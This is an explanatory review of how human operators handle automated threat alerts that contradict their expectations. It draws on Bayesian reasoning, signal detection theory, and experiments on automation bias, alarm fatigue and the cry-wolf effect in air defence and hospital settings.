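# How human operators respond to automated threat alerts that contradict what they expect

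## What it means for an alert to contradict its operator

A threat alert is an automated signal that an attack, intrusion or other danger is present. Radar stations, missile-warning centres, corporate security offices and hospital wards all depend on such alerts, and a person usually decides how to respond. Most alerts are easy to handle because they fit what the person already believed or because little is at stake. The hard cases are those in which an alert conflicts with what the person has reason to believe. Operators in these cases have deferred to the machine, overruled it, looked for more evidence or ignored it, and each response has sometimes been right and sometimes disastrous.

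### The operator's position

Automated alerts work in much the same way across trades, though the equipment differs. A sensor picks up a signal, such as a radar echo, an odd login, or an irregular heartbeat. A rule or a statistical model sorts the reading into a class, such as hostile or friendly, and a display shows the class to the operator, often without much of the evidence behind it. A system that classifies a situation or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person is called a decision aid. The operator already has beliefs about the situation, based on the flight schedule, the morning's briefing, or what the same alarm turned out to mean before. The operator also has limited time to decide, because the missile could land or the patient could die in the meantime.

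An alert and the operator's belief usually rest on different information. The system classifies sensor data that the operator may never see in raw form, while the operator knows things that no sensor measures. A disagreement is therefore useful evidence that either the classification or the belief is mistaken, though it doesn't show which.

Experiments have found conflicting effects of time pressure on how much people depend on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of decision aids in pathology, cites one experiment in which hurried people depended on it more and another in which they depended on it less. Some theorists have argued that time pressure should increase dependence because it adds to mental load.

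An operator overrides an alert by deciding against what the machine reports or recommends. If time allows, the operator can cross-check the alert against other evidence, such as a second radar, a phone call or a look at the patient, before accepting or rejecting it. Air-defence crews can cross-check with identification friend or foe (IFF), which queries an aircraft's transponder to establish that it is friendly. An aircraft that sends no reply may be hostile or may have a broken transponder. Some organisations make the cross-check mandatory through a confirmation requirement, under which a second sensor, person or step must support an alert before anyone acts on it.

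### Two directions of conflict

An unexpected alarm is an alert that signals a threat when the operator expects none. Suppose an air-defence operator is working a night shift in peacetime. A mail plane crosses her sector at four every morning. Tonight at four, the display marks a contact on that route as hostile. She thinks it is the mail plane, and she has three minutes to decide whether to send up fighters.

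Suppose a team guarding an air base has been expecting an attack drone all evening because of an intelligence warning. At dusk a slow, low contact turns towards the runway, and the display labels it a civil light aircraft. The team's commander feels sure it is the drone and has under a minute to decide whether to fire. This is an unexpected all-clear, in which the person expects a threat but the machine's data indicate that the object is harmless.

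In both cases a person doubts a machine, but overriding it has opposite effects. The radar operator who overrides the unexpected alarm leaves the fighters on the ground, while the commander who overrides the unexpected all-clear opens fire. People who want a human in the chain to restrain the machine generally have the radar operator in mind. At the air base, the machine's all-clear is the restraint, and the human is the one who might remove it.

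Concern about blame may also lead operators to treat an unexpected alarm differently from an unexpected all-clear. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a survey experiment on military decision aids, cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action with equivalent outcomes. An operator who shares that attitude, or expects superiors to share it, has a reason to dismiss an unexpected alarm and accept an unexpected all-clear. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments with decision aids, considered whether people instead have an "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing, which would push operators to accept the alarm and dismiss the all-clear.

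### Four outcomes

In either direction, the operator can follow the machine or reject it, and the machine can be right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues used these four outcomes to score an experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's, then received advice and could change their answer. The table gives the researchers' labels for the four outcomes and applies them to the two invented cases.

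| What happens | Label | Mail-plane route, display shows "hostile" | Air base, display shows "civil aircraft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator follows, machine right | Correct use | Fighters meet a real intruder | The team spares a civilian pilot |
| Operator follows, machine wrong | Automation bias | Fighters go up against the mail plane | The drone reaches the runway |
| Operator rejects, machine right | Algorithm aversion | An intruder crosses unchallenged | The team shoots at a civilian |
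| Operator rejects, machine wrong | Correct reject | The mail plane lands as usual | The team fires on the drone |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking the available evidence, even when that evidence contradicts the output. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have given a better result. Engineers still commonly use Parasuraman and Riley's older terms for similar ideas, "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its counterpart. Writers on military AI have worried more about automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues think aversion can do equal harm. Their example is a warship's crew who, by their account, rejected a correct "civilian" identification.

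The labels need care because a bias is a habit of mind, and the table's cells record only results. A radar operator might check everything within reach, find nothing against the alert, follow it, and turn out to be wrong, even though she did the checking that automation bias leaves out. Similarly, an operator who rejects a correct alert is not necessarily averse to automation. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure of aversion cannot separate people who distrusted the advice from people who were confident in their first answer. Results like theirs show how often people ended up in each cell but provide much less evidence about why.

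The definitions allow one person to show both. The radar operator may dismiss a correct warning about the four o'clock contact because she knows the mail plane, and an hour later accept a wrong label on an unfamiliar aircraft because she has no opinion of her own about it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), an article on how people behave towards automated auditors, likewise describes attitudes to algorithms as varying with context, from aversion in some settings to appreciation in others.

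The experimental figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. When an AI system's advice contradicted a participant's first answer, and the participant could check the image against a guide, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and rejected right advice in 45.1%. For cadets, the shares were 3.9% and 44.4%. Each percentage is a share of all the trials with conflicting AI advice in that group, whether the advice was right or wrong. Both groups therefore made both errors on the same task, but because Kahn and colleagues counted trials rather than people, the figures do not show how many individuals made both.

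Researchers disagree about how aversion and automation bias are related. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, places them at opposite ends of one spectrum, which would mean that anything that moved people away from one error would move them towards the other. Kahn and colleagues hold that the two are distinct. In their view, someone strongly biased towards the machine cannot also be very averse to it, but losing the bias does not make a person averse. Their comparison of cadets with the public favours this view. The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did, yet rejected good advice at about the same rate, whereas a single spectrum would predict that they rejected it more often. This is limited evidence, however, because it comes from one comparison between two groups, three years apart.

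### When the machine is silent

The table covers only cases in which the machine gives some output. Operators also make mistakes when it gives none, and the literature has a second pair of terms that includes these mistakes. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated alert or recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light came on. An omission error is failing to act on a real problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot overlooks a falling pressure gauge because no light came on. A wrong "harmless" label falls somewhere between the two. The operator does nothing, as in an omission error, but relies on an explicit classification.

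Skitka suggests two reasons people might make a commission error, that is, follow a wrong directive from the machine. They might never look at the other instruments, or they might look, see the contradiction, and believe the machine anyway. A better instrument layout could help operators who do not look, but would do little for those who look and still believe the machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments, gives attention a central role in both kinds of error, and reports automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

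The machine's own errors are false alarms, when it reports a danger that is absent, and misses, when it gives no alert for a real danger. Lowering the threshold for an alert reduces misses but increases false alarms. Engineers who regard a missed attack as the worst outcome tend to choose a low threshold, which leaves operators with more false alarms.

Operators can trust a warning system in two ways. Compliance is responding as the system indicates when it gives an alert, and reliance is not acting or checking when it is silent. Meyer drew this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which analyzes how people should respond to warnings and what determines how they actually respond. The idea came from an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings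 were but kept responding to worthless ones throughout. They found worthless warnings especially hard to ignore when the display merged them with the information they were judging.

A single figure for "trust in the system" can hide the difference between compliance and reliance. A guard who runs to every alarm but still walks the fence every hour, because he suspects that the sensors miss things, has high compliance and low reliance. An unexpected alarm tests compliance, while a blank screen tests reliance when the operator expects an attack.

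### Fatigue and disbelief

Operators who have sat through many false alarms often respond slowly to the next one, or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect. Alarm fatigue is a broader term for reduced response to alerts among people exposed to many of them, most of which need no action. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue but no agreed definition, with many authors describing it only loosely. The review also notes that too many true alarms can cause alarm fatigue. The cry-wolf effect, by contrast, depends on the alarms having been false.

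The radar operator at four in the morning has noticed the alert and thought about it, and she doubts it because it clashes with something she knows. It might be the first "hostile" label she has seen in ten years. Alarm fatigue is different, because a fatigued operator may hardly consider the alert at all. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes its most dangerous form as conditioned inattention, an unspoken assumption that any given alarm is unlikely to be life-threatening, and contrasts this with active dismissal. An intensive-care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that when the same alarm has sounded for days on one patient, the nurse silences it without checking.

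Records of doctors' responses also tie fatigue to volume and repetition. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined how 112 primary-care clinicians around New York responded to computer alerts over three and a half years. For each additional reminder that a clinician received per patient visit, the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower. It was a further 10% lower for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Nor did clinicians respond less and less to six newly introduced reminders as the months passed, which counts against the idea that people simply become numb to a familiar signal. (An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find such a decline, from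 about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.)

Disbelief can exist without fatigue. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, and so "there's no fatigue involved". The cry-wolf effect can involve both, since a history of false alarms can dull attention and can also give an attentive operator a sound reason to doubt the next alert. The difference matters in practice because cutting the number of alerts may help a ward where staff have stopped listening, but not an officer who receives one alert in a career and does not believe it.

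### Kinds of evidence

There are four kinds of evidence about how operators behave, each with different strengths. Mathematical models calculate how strongly a person should believe an alert, given how often the danger occurs and how often the machine errs. They provide a standard for judging operators' behaviour but do not describe what operators actually do.

Experiments give the best evidence on causes because the researcher knows on every trial whether the machine was right and can vary one condition while holding the others fixed. But they don't fully reproduce real conditions. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft task, nobody died if participants made a wrong decision, and they knew a decision was coming every few seconds, whereas a real operator may wait years for one.

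Accident investigations study real events and can identify causes that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. For example, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces overreliance to the individual user, the design of the equipment, and the organisation's training and rules. It examines the organisational causes by comparing how two American armed services ran their air-defence systems. But investigations usually begin because something went wrong. Overrides that turn out well produce fewer reports, so a collection of accidents cannot show how often overriding is a mistake.

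Field records, such as hospital alert logs, cover very large numbers of alerts, on ordinary days as well as bad ones, but they often don't show whether each alert was correct. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts and could not review by hand which were appropriate, so they used repetition as a proxy for uselessness. A log like this can show that clinicians rejected most of the alerts they saw, but not how often they were right to reject them.

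## How much an operator should believe an alert

An operator who gets an unexpected alert has to weigh it against what she believed a moment earlier. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to do so. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

*odds of a threat after the alert = odds before it × (chance of an alert if there is a threat ÷ chance of an alert if there is none)*

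The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how strong the alert is as evidence, whatever the operator believed to begin with.

### Base rates

Suppose the base rate of threats is 1 in every 1,000 aircraft a detector examines. The detector catches 99% of threats and gives a false alarm for 1% of harmless aircraft, so the likelihood ratio of an alert is 99. An alert therefore raises the odds that an aircraft is a threat from 1:999 to 99:999, a probability of about 9%.

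Counting aircraft gives the same answer. Among 100,000 aircraft there are 100 threats, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless aircraft. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or 9%, are therefore true. This share is the detector's positive predictive value. The detector is very good, but the share is low because harmless aircraft are so common. An alert is still strong evidence, since it makes a threat about 90 times as likely as before. When the detector gives no alert, the chance of a threat falls to about 1 in 99,000.

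The radar operator on the mail-plane route has reason to think hostile contacts are even rarer at four in the morning. If she puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, a "hostile" label from this detector raises it to only about 1%, so her doubt is reasonable. If the air-base commander puts the chance of a drone at 50% because of the intelligence warning, a "civil" label, treated as this detector's all-clear, should cut it to 1%. To still think a drone more likely than not, the commander would need to have been more than 99% sure of it before the label appeared, and people often feel sure on much weaker grounds than that.

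### A second detector

If a second detector of the same quality also gives an alert, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the operator can multiply the odds by 99 again. The odds become 9,801 to 999, or a chance of about 91%. If the second detector gives no alert, that exactly cancels the first alert, and the chance returns to 1 in 1,000.

Two detectors are independent here if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two radars of the same make may both mistake a flock of birds for an aircraft, in which case the second alert adds much less evidence that the threat is real. How much it adds depends on how often the second detector repeats the first one's false alarms. The table varies that rate and keeps everything else in the example fixed.

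| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of a threat when both give an alert |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

A modest overlap in two detectors' failures removes most of the gain from a second alert. If the detectors always fail together, the second alert adds nothing. Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a radar and an infrared camera, are less likely to share a fault, but they may still feed the same software. A colleague who looks at the same radar track and agrees with the label may also be repeating the first error.

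Requiring agreement also makes the team miss more threats. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compares several rules for combining two judgements, including two that Pollack and Madans proposed in 1964. Under one rule, the team reports a threat only if both members report it. For two independent detectors like those above, this cuts false alarms from 1% of harmless cases to 0.01% but raises missed threats from 1% to 2%. Under the other rule, the team reports a threat if either member does. Misses then fall to 0.01%, but false alarms rise to about 2%, so only 5% of the team's alerts are true.

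### When to act

A 9% chance of a threat may or may not justify a response, depending on the costs. Let *p* be the probability of a threat, *F* the cost of responding when there is none, and *M* the cost of failing to respond when there is one. Responding then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not responding has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Responding is the better choice when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

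If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false response, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The 9% alert is above it, so the operator should respond even though the alert is probably false. Responding to all 1,098 alerts would produce 999 false responses, while ignoring them all would produce 99 misses, which are as bad as 1,980 false responses. The ratio might be roughly this when the response is sending up a fighter to look at an aircraft.

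If a wrong shot and a missed threat are equally harmful, the operator should fire only when the probability that the threat is real exceeds 50%. After one alert it is only 9%. Shooting down an aircraft that turns out to be an airliner may be at least as harmful as missing a real threat, and nobody can undo it, so the operator should hold fire and look for more evidence. Two independent alerts would raise the probability to 91%, which is above the threshold. But if a wrong shot is 20 times as harmful as a miss, the threshold rises to 95%, and even two independent alerts are not enough.

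An operator can be right to respond to an alert they think is probably false, or to wait when they think it is probably true.

The formula assumes that a response prevents the whole loss. If sending fighters would stop only half of real attacks, *M* should include only the loss prevented, which raises the threshold in the example from about 5% to about 9%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

This section has so far treated the detector's error rates as fixed, but designers can reduce missed threats by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. A detector measures the strength of the evidence that an aircraft is a threat. Threats produce stronger evidence on average than harmless aircraft, but the two ranges overlap, so some harmless aircraft look more threatening than some real threats. The detector gives an alert when the evidence passes a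 cut-off called the criterion.

Sensitivity is how well the detector separates threats from harmless cases. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, its measure is *d′*, the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of threats that the detector catches, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. The measure of the criterion is *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)], which is zero when the detector has no bias towards either answer. It is negative when the detector gives alerts readily and positive when it gives them sparingly. The example detector has a *c* of 0 and a *d′* of 4.65, close to the 5 that Bartlett and McCarley describe as near perfect.

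The next table moves this detector's criterion while leaving its sensitivity alone.

| Criterion | Threats caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts per 100,000 aircraft | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99.9% | 5% | about 5,100 | 2.0% |
| Neutral | 99% | 1% | 1,098 | 9.0% |
| Strict | 94% | 0.1% | 194 | 48.5% |

The best setting depends on the probability of a threat, the harm from errors and the value of correct responses (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*). For this detector acting alone, the neutral setting would be best if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

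### Machine and person in series

Operators rarely leave the decision to the machine, which changes the machine's best setting. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms in which an automated monitor watches a process and alerts a person, who may then examine the data, confirm or reject the machine's decision, and act. Sorkin and Woods modelled the machine and the person as two noisy detectors whose errors are partly correlated.

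Bartlett and McCarley describe a related model by Robinson and Sorkin in which the machine judges first and the operator adjusts her criterion for acting to its output. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, she should act only when her own evidence has a likelihood ratio above (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the probability of a threat given the machine's output. In the running example, this threshold is 999 without a machine, falls to about 10 after an alert, and rises to about 99,000 when there is no alert. She should therefore treat the same suspicious turn by an aircraft very differently depending on whether the machine has issued an alert.

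If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false response, the required ratio after an alert falls to about 0.5, so the operator should respond unless her own evidence favours "harmless" by about two to one.

Suppose she judges each aircraft herself, but much less accurately than the machine, with a *d′* of 2. With a neutral criterion, she would catch 84% of threats and wrongly suspect 16% of harmless aircraft. If her errors are independent of the machine's and she uses the right criterion, she will respond to about 90 of the 99 true alerts and only 255 of the 999 false ones. Her total loss is then about 430 units, compared with 999 for responding to everything. A fairly poor judge can therefore improve on a very good machine if she has evidence of her own. According to Bartlett and McCarley, experiments show that people move their criterion in the right direction after an alert, but not far enough.

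Designers usually choose the setting that gives the machine the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for machine and operator together, because how the operator monitors depends on what the machine sends. They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting the machine to the operator's workload.

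In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 100,000 aircraft a week, 100 of which are threats, and the operator has time to deal with 200 alerts. At the neutral setting, she receives 1,098 alerts, and if she picks 200 at random, she will reach about 18 of the threats. At the strict setting, she receives 194 alerts, so she can deal with them all and reach 94 threats. The operator and detector together therefore miss far fewer threats at the strict setting, even though the detector itself misses more.

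The best setting for the operator and machine together can also be looser than the best one for the machine alone. A looser setting might suit an operator with plenty of time and good evidence, because she can weed out false alarms but may never look at a threat the machine didn't flag. However, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, Wickens and Colcombe take from Sorkin and Woods the warning that a person and a machine may do better than the person alone only when the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

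A plain alert also discards information, because the operator sees "hostile" whether the evidence barely passed the criterion or passed it by a wide margin. In Bartlett and McCarley's most efficient model, the machine shows the strength of its evidence, and the operator averages it with her own, giving more weight to the more sensitive source. If their errors are independent, the pair's *d′* is the square root of the sum of their squared *d′* values. For the machine and operator above, that is about 5.1.

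### Why compliance and reliance should differ

An alert and a silence are separate pieces of evidence, and a machine may be trustworthy in one but not the other. Meyer based his distinction between compliance and reliance on this point. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* illustrates this with a cockpit system that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. The pilot needs to know how often the warning is true when it comes on, and how often there is no ice when it stays off (the negative predictive value).

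Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should therefore depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value. Suppose a second detector catches 49.5% of threats and gives a false alarm for 0.5% of harmless aircraft. Its likelihood ratio is 99, the same as the example detector's, so its alerts are also true 9% of the time and an operator should respond to them just as readily. But when the second detector is silent, the chance of a threat is about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 99,000 for the example detector, so the operator has far more reason to keep searching.

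Wiczorek and colleagues measure compliance and reliance separately. They estimate a person's criterion for reporting a threat without a machine's help and compare it with the criterion after an alert and after an all-clear. Compliance is how much more readily the person reports a threat after an alert, and reliance is how much less readily they report one after an all-clear. A value of zero means the person ignores that signal.

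Loosening a machine's criterion usually shifts compliance and reliance in opposite directions, as Wickens and Colcombe point out. In the table above, moving from the strict to the loose setting lowers the share of alerts that are true from 48.5% to 2%. It also lowers the chance that a threat is present when the machine is silent, from about 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 700,000. An operator who understood the change would therefore comply less with the machine's alerts and rely more on its silence.

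Meyer's argument concerns what operators should do. Dixon and colleagues, among others, have found that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. This can be rational if the operator does not know the machine's error rates. Frequent false alarms could mean that the designer set a low threshold for alerts, in which case silence is especially reassuring, but they could also mean that the machine is bad at distinguishing threats from non-threats.

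### What the models leave out

The calculations above need numbers that operators often lack. Error rates are hard to learn when threats are rare. If a detector has examined 300 harmless aircraft without a false alarm, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. If no attack has ever happened, the hit rate can be estimated only from tests. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate also makes an alert less credible. An operator who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should use the average, about 5%. Her next alert then has only a 2% chance of being true.

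It may not be clear what counts as a threat. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out that standard signal detection theory puts every state of the world into exactly one of two categories, signal or noise. A lost military aircraft that strays over a border does not fit neatly into either.

Tests measure how often the detector catches threats that are not trying to defeat it, so the results may not hold against an intelligent enemy. If an attacker can make a drone look like a light aircraft half the time, the "civil" label that should have cut the commander's estimate from 50% to 1% now cuts it only to 34%. An attacker may also choose the mail-plane route at four in the morning because he knows the operator expects a harmless contact there. Years of quiet nights are then poor evidence about this one. A single trick may also fool two different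 sensors, which would make them much less independent than they were in testing.

The action threshold covers only two choices, responding and not responding, but an operator can often wait. Wickens and Colcombe note that the information used to predict aircraft conflicts becomes more reliable the longer the operator delays a response. But some threats will get through during the delay. For the 9% alert with costs of 1 and 20, a cross-check that always gives the right answer is worth doing before responding if the delay would let through fewer than about half of the real threats. For the irreversible response with equal costs, the operator should not act on the alert alone, so even a slow check is better than none unless the check itself is costly.

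The most important point for an operator whose beliefs conflict with an alert is that Bayes' rule takes those beliefs as given. If threats are 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the same alert has a 50% chance of being true. An operator who starts by putting the chance of a threat at one in a million will still be only 1% sure after two independent detectors agree, and one who starts at zero will never change her mind. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether the starting figure is wrong. A base rate from years of peace may be accurate until the day a war begins, when the operator most needs to change her mind in response to an alert.

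## Experiments on repeated false alarms

An operator who works with an alarm for years gets a sense of how often it is false. Psychologists study how this happens by giving people an alarm that is often wrong and recording how their responses change.

The cry-wolf effect takes its name from *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book of experiments by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He threatened participants with an electric shock and gave them three successive warnings, A, B and C, as it approached. They had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did acted as soon as warning A began. Breznitz found that false alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour, and he then put participants under time pressure to see whether one effect could occur without the other. Other experiments in the book varied the pace of the warnings and the probability of the threat, or tried to restore a warning's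 credibility by explaining why earlier alarms had been false.

A drop in fear does not show that someone has stopped believing a warning. In an earlier experiment, Hess and Breznitz measured the heart rates of 96 people who waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. This group relaxed when the task ended, and their heart rates indicated less fear than those of the people who had only waited, even though they still knew the shock was coming.

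### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and sounded alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, answering about a quarter of them when a quarter were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other students answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

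Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor policy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. To that person, every alarm has the same chance of being true, so the best response is the same for all of them. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

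Matching does much worse when a miss is more harmful than a false response. The table shows the total harm from 100 alarms if a false response causes 1 unit of harm and a miss causes 20.

| Alarms that are true | Answer all | Ignore all | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 500 | 394 |
| 50% | 50 | 1,000 | 525 |
| 75% | 25 | 1,500 | 394 |

Schuler and Yang report in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* that a minority of participants in Bliss and colleagues' experiment tended to ignore alarms that were true 25% of the time and to answer those that were true 75% of the time. These participants did better than the majority if missing a true alarm is considered as bad as answering a false one.

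People can have good reasons to answer only some alarms. A busy person might answer during lulls, and someone who ignores every alarm may never find out that an engineer has repaired the alarm system. It's not clear that such reasons explain the students' behaviour. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation on the same experiment, reports that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm changed response rates only modestly.

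### False alarms and misses tested separately

Bliss's experiment varied how often alarms were true, so it could not show whether false alarms also change what people do when the alarm is silent. In theory they should not, if people know they can trust the silence. Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the students had to calculate whether its value was within a safe range.

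The experiment had four groups of eight participants. One group had no aid, and another had an error-free aid that spoke an alert for every failure. The third group's aid also caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms in the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The third group's alerts and the fourth group's silences were therefore each correct 56% of the time. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

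| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' sensitivity to failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure, all trials | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alert | n/a | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with true alerts | n/a | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with false alerts | n/a | n/a | 35% | n/a |
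| Agreement with correct silences | n/a | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with silences that missed a failure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 5% |

False alarms reduced compliance. Participants whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with a perfect aid. They were also slower and less accurate than people with no aid. They eventually accepted most true alerts, which suggests that they were checking the gauge first, but they still made commission errors on about a third of the false alerts. Misses had no measurable effect on compliance, and participants whose aid never gave a false alarm responded to its alerts at once.

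The effect of false alarms on reliance depends on how reliance is measured. Participants whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a problem had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet they were apparently watching it anyway, since their joystick error in the quiet seconds before any alert averaged 243, compared with no more than 131 for people with a perfect aid. In their final decisions, they still agreed with 92% of correct silences, almost the same as the 93% for people with a perfect aid.

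Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had earlier reported weaker evidence in the same direction in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone and found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the gauges that the alarms monitored. Dixon and colleagues say the study had too little statistical power to support a strong conclusion. Rice and McCarley (2011) asked people to detect targets with an automated aid, and also found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance.

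Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alerts may be distracting. People may look at the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alert faster, although those who had false alarms took longer. Or false alarms may be easier to notice than misses, so people come to think the machine is bad at everything.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) examined the last explanation in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Sixty-eight participants monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions, and the researchers made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. Participants complied more with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, and relied more on the one prone to false alarms. The similar loss of trust suggests that false alarms are not especially damaging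 to trust when people notice both errors equally. The study compared two faulty aids, so it doesn't show that false alarms leave reliance unaffected.

*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation by one of the experiment's co-authors, adds that the faulty aids were right 70% of the time. Trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. People may therefore keep checking when an aid is silent for reasons other than distrust, such as a fear of missing something.

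Together, the experiments show that false alarms reliably reduce compliance. False alarms can also make people watch more closely when there is no alarm, but there is weaker evidence that they make people decide a threat is present when the machine has not signaled one.

### When people can check

In many of these tasks, people could check whether a doubtful alarm was true instead of just obeying or ignoring it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments that varied whether participants could check an alarm, how much effort a check took, and how heavy their workload was. According to Schuler and Yang, the cry-wolf effect was smaller when participants could check. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, report that participants cross-checked most alarms from an unreliable system instead of ignoring them. They also say that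 when the absence of an alarm became slightly less trustworthy, reliance fell disproportionately.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined the results of many such experiments. When the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were correct) was 10 percentage points lower, people obeyed about 7 points fewer alarms without checking and cross-checked about 5 points more. If those figures are comparable, the drop in obedience came mostly from people checking more alarms and only slightly from people ignoring more. A similar fall in the probability that silence meant no threat raised cross-checks by about 9 points, though the difference between the two increases in cross-checking was only marginally significant.

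When checking an alarm takes little time, the cry-wolf effect may not appear. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students operate a simulated drill and switch to a hidden window when a tone signalled that a cart was ready. The four versions of the alarm were equally sensitive, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 15%. Students responded to about 97% of alarms, and the rate did not differ reliably between versions. Responding took students away from the drill only briefly, to look at the cart, and more than half of the alarms were true in every version.

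Reliability can also make no difference because people ignore every alarm. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. How people respond therefore depends on the effort and usefulness of looking, as well as the number of false alarms.

Wiczorek and Meyer examined how the apparent stakes affect checking. They showed 72 students a blurry grid of nine digits for one second, and an aid indicated whether it contained a 3. Participants could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the grid for another three seconds. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. Half the participants thought of the task as cancer screening with an alarm system, and the rest as sorting two kinds of tissue with a decision aid.

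The scoring favored checking, which meant taking a second look. Someone who learned nothing from the first glance and followed an aid that was right 80% of the time would average 6 points per picture. Checking would average 8 if the second look always revealed the answer. On that assumption, checking was worthwhile unless the aid was right more than 90% of the time, and none of the aids was that accurate.

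Participants checked more often when they thought they were screening for cancer, although the points were the same in both versions. They also checked more after "no target" than after "target", even when both answers were equally trustworthy. This fits the idea that people worry more about missing a danger than about responding to a false one, but the same difference appeared in the tissue version, where neither answer was supposed to be worse. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that looking for a 3 may have made the task feel like a search for a target in both versions.

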